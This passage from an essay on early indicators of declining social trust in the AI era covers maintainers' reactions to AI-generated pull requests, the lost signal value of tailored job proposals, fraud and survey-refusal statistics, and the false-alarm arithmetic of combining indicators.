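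- They may need less help. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, describes projects that refuse outside pull requests partly because the maintainers prefer to use their own AI agents.

Some maintainers now favor people with a known stake in the project. Lamb used to give priority to newcomers but now plans to focus on people who use the software (*My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, 2026). This resembles a move from generalized to particularized trust. However, Lamb also thinks that newcomers now learn more from AI tools than from maintainers' feedback, so there is less reason to spend time on them.

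Counts of bad submissions are hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number of pull requests maintainers flagged as low-quality AI work rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. The later decline could mean that submissions improved or that maintainers stopped recognizing AI's work. Some maintainers had flagged a submission only because it looked AI-made. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) supports the first explanation, reporting that AI-made fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year.

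The share of reports that maintainers confirm as valid is a better indicator than the number of rules or flags. It responded quickly to AI, it can rise as well as fall, and maintainers have little reason to distort it. It measures whether reports from strangers are worth attention, which is closer to trustworthiness than to trust. Researchers would need to pool data from many projects, since one project's payments or reporting system can change who sends reports.

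It would also miss betrayal by insiders. Chiang notes that in two major attacks on open-source software, the malicious versions came from accounts that projects already trusted. Limits on newcomers would not have stopped these attacks.

### Written job applications

Employers used to learn something about applicants from a carefully written application, because writing one took effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much employers valued that effort on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs. Before chatbots, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26. This was a substantial advantage, since most employers were choosing among bids of $30 to $250.

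After chatbots spread, employers gave much less weight to tailored proposals. They had good reason to, because well-tailored proposals no longer predicted who would complete the job. Employers had lost confidence in a kind of evidence, which is different from losing trust in people.

Galdin and Silbert then used a model to simulate the market with no informative proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The number of jobs filled fell by only 1.5%, so counting completed deals would have barely revealed the change. Reputation on the site could not replace the lost information, because reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

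The dollar value of a tailored proposal is a precise measure, and it could rise again if applicants found a credible way to prove their effort. Its main weakness is that calculating it requires a platform's private records. The platform could also change the result by redesigning its application form. Researchers could also learn about trust in strangers by tracking how much extra employers pay to rehire someone they already know.

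### Fraud and impersonation figures

Police forces and consumer agencies publish counts of reported fraud and the money lost to it. These figures are useful for judging whether distrust is warranted.

Fraud reports are an unreliable guide to how much fraud occurs. Suppose 1,000 people are victims in a month and 10% report it. If a publicity campaign raises that share to 15%, the official count rises from 100 to 150 with no change in fraud. News coverage of AI scams could easily have this effect, and it could lower trust in the same month. The rise in reports would then look like an early warning of the fall in trust, even though the coverage caused both.

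Losses can also fall while trust declines. Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 calls and 1% succeed, leaving 100 victims. Cheap voice cloning then lets them make 20,000 calls, but people have become so wary that only 0.4% succeed, leaving 80 victims. The official figures would show an improvement even though fraud attempts have doubled and people trust callers much less.

Fraud is also difficult to attribute to AI. Victims often cannot tell whether a voice was cloned or a message was machine-written, and fraud can grow because of new payment methods or better-organized criminals.

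A monthly survey of a random sample could avoid several of these problems. It would ask people how many strangers had contacted them in the past week, how many of those approaches were fraudulent and whether they had lost money. The share of fraudulent approaches corresponds to the quantity that determined whether trust was worthwhile in the worked example of strangers proposing deals. People will misjudge some approaches, so researchers should compare the answers with phone companies' records of blocked calls.

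### Survey refusal

Answering a survey means trusting a stranger with personal information, so refusals might rise as trust falls. Das and Forrester (2025), in *Do People Trust Enough to Respond to Surveys?*, compared the response rates of 13 American surveys with the General Social Survey's trust measures. Higher response rates went with more trust in other people and more confidence in institutions.

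The evidence is weaker than it seems. Das and Forrester's fitted lines start close to zero, and a line that starts at zero must slope upwards to reach any positive response rate, even if the two series never move together. The slopes are steepest for the media and the press, at about 6.5, and shallowest for science and medicine, at about 1.5. We would expect that pattern if the slopes mainly reflected how few people have great confidence in each institution. Two series that both decline over decades also tend to correlate, whatever caused each decline.

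Survey refusal has many causes besides AI. Pew's response rate fell from 27% in 2000 to about 9% in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, according to the Gardner Policy Institute at the University of Utah. Caller ID lets people ignore unknown numbers, and survey organizations can also affect refusal when they change what they pay participants, their questionnaires or how often they call back.

A rise in survey refusals is a useful warning that surveys, like trust games, may be losing their least trusting participants. Interviewers could record how many people refuse because they suspect a scam, which would be more informative than the total number of refusals.

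### Frequent short questions

The most direct option is to ask a few questions about trust every month. Suppose a panel recruited by address supplies a new random group of 1,000 members each time, and about a third give the trusting answer. Ignoring weighting, comparing two months could reliably detect a change of about 6 percentage points. Comparing all the answers from one year with those from the next could detect a change of 1.7 points.

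The survey should ask separately about trust in a stranger met in person, an unknown caller and an anonymous online account. AI fraud would probably lower trust in callers and online accounts first. If trust in strangers met in person then fell too, wariness would be spreading from calls and online accounts to people in general.

To measure trust in institutions, the survey could ask people whether they checked the last message they received from a bank or public office before acting on it. More checking would suggest less trust, as in the model by Perret and colleagues, unless checking had become easier. Also asking how long the check took would help distinguish lower trust from easier checking.

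Monthly survey questions can show improvement as easily as decline, and nobody earns much by manipulating them. But as with less frequent surveys, official warnings and the preceding questions affect the answers.

### False alarms

Even a good indicator will often be wrong if real falls in trust are rare. Suppose trust falls substantially in 5% of periods. An indicator catches 80% of these falls, and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other periods. The chance that an alarm is right is:

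(0.05 × 0.80)/(0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 30%

In 1,000 periods there would be 50 real falls, and the indicator would catch 40 of them. It would also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950 periods.

Requiring two indicators to agree helps a great deal if their errors are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Both would detect 64% of real falls (0.80 × 0.80), and both would give a false alarm in only 1% of other periods (0.10 × 0.10). The table also includes a case where half of one indicator's false alarms coincide with the other's.

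| Rule for raising an alarm, over 1,000 periods | Real falls caught, out of 50 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two independent indicators agree | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Two indicators agree, but half their false alarms coincide | 32 | 47.5 | 40% |
| Either of two independent indicators | 48 | 180.5 | 21% |

The indicators are probably not independent, because the same event can affect several of them at once. A television report about voice cloning could prompt people to report old frauds and make them warier of callers in the same week. A new AI model could reduce questions on Stack Overflow and increase pull requests on GitHub. Indicators from different places, with different likely errors, are better than two measures of the same community. A comparison series can remove some shared influences, as the neighboring lake did in the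 ecological experiment.

Watching more indicators raises the chance of a false alarm. If six independent indicators each have a 10% false-alarm rate, at least one will give a false alarm in 47% of periods without a real fall in trust or cooperation. Researchers should therefore choose a few indicators in advance and publish the level at which each will count as an alarm. A stricter level can be worthwhile even with one indicator. If real falls occur in 5% of periods, and the stricter level catches only half of them but cuts the false-alarm rate to 2%, 57% of alarms will be correct.

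All these percentages are illustrative. If real falls occurred in only 1% of periods, about 7% of the original indicator's alarms would be correct. Researchers could estimate false-alarm rates from data collected before generative AI, but they can't estimate how many AI-caused falls an indicator would catch because they have no record of such falls.

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on if a needless response would do little harm. If 30% of alarms are correct, an organization that runs a large survey after every alarm would run three to four surveys for each real fall in trust it finds. That rate of false alarms may be acceptable for deciding to run a survey, but not for announcing that society is losing trust.

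### A recommended set

Four indicators seem worth collecting together: trust in strangers, how honest strangers are when they contact people, cooperation on shared work, and confidence in institutions. Three of them could come from one monthly survey, which would keep costs down but make their errors less independent. The figure for cooperation comes separately, from open-source projects. Programmers aren't typical of the public, so this figure needs to be confirmed with a game played by a representative sample, such as a repeat of the climate experiment by Falk and colleagues.

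| Early indicator | Sign of decline | Sign of improvement | Slower measure to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in a stranger met in person, an unknown caller and an anonymous account | Lower trust spreads from callers and accounts to the stranger met in person | Trust in all three rises | Standard trust question in a large random-sample survey with an unchanged survey mode |
| Share of strangers' approaches that prove fraudulent | The share rises | The share falls | Standard trust question in a household panel, compared between areas with more and less fraud |
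| Share of outsiders' reports that open-source projects confirm as valid | The share falls across many projects | The share rises | Cooperation game with a representative sample and unchanged rules |
| Share of people who check official messages before acting on them | Checking rises although it has not become easier | Checking falls while fraud stays level or falls | Confidence in the same institution in the OECD Trust Survey or a national survey |
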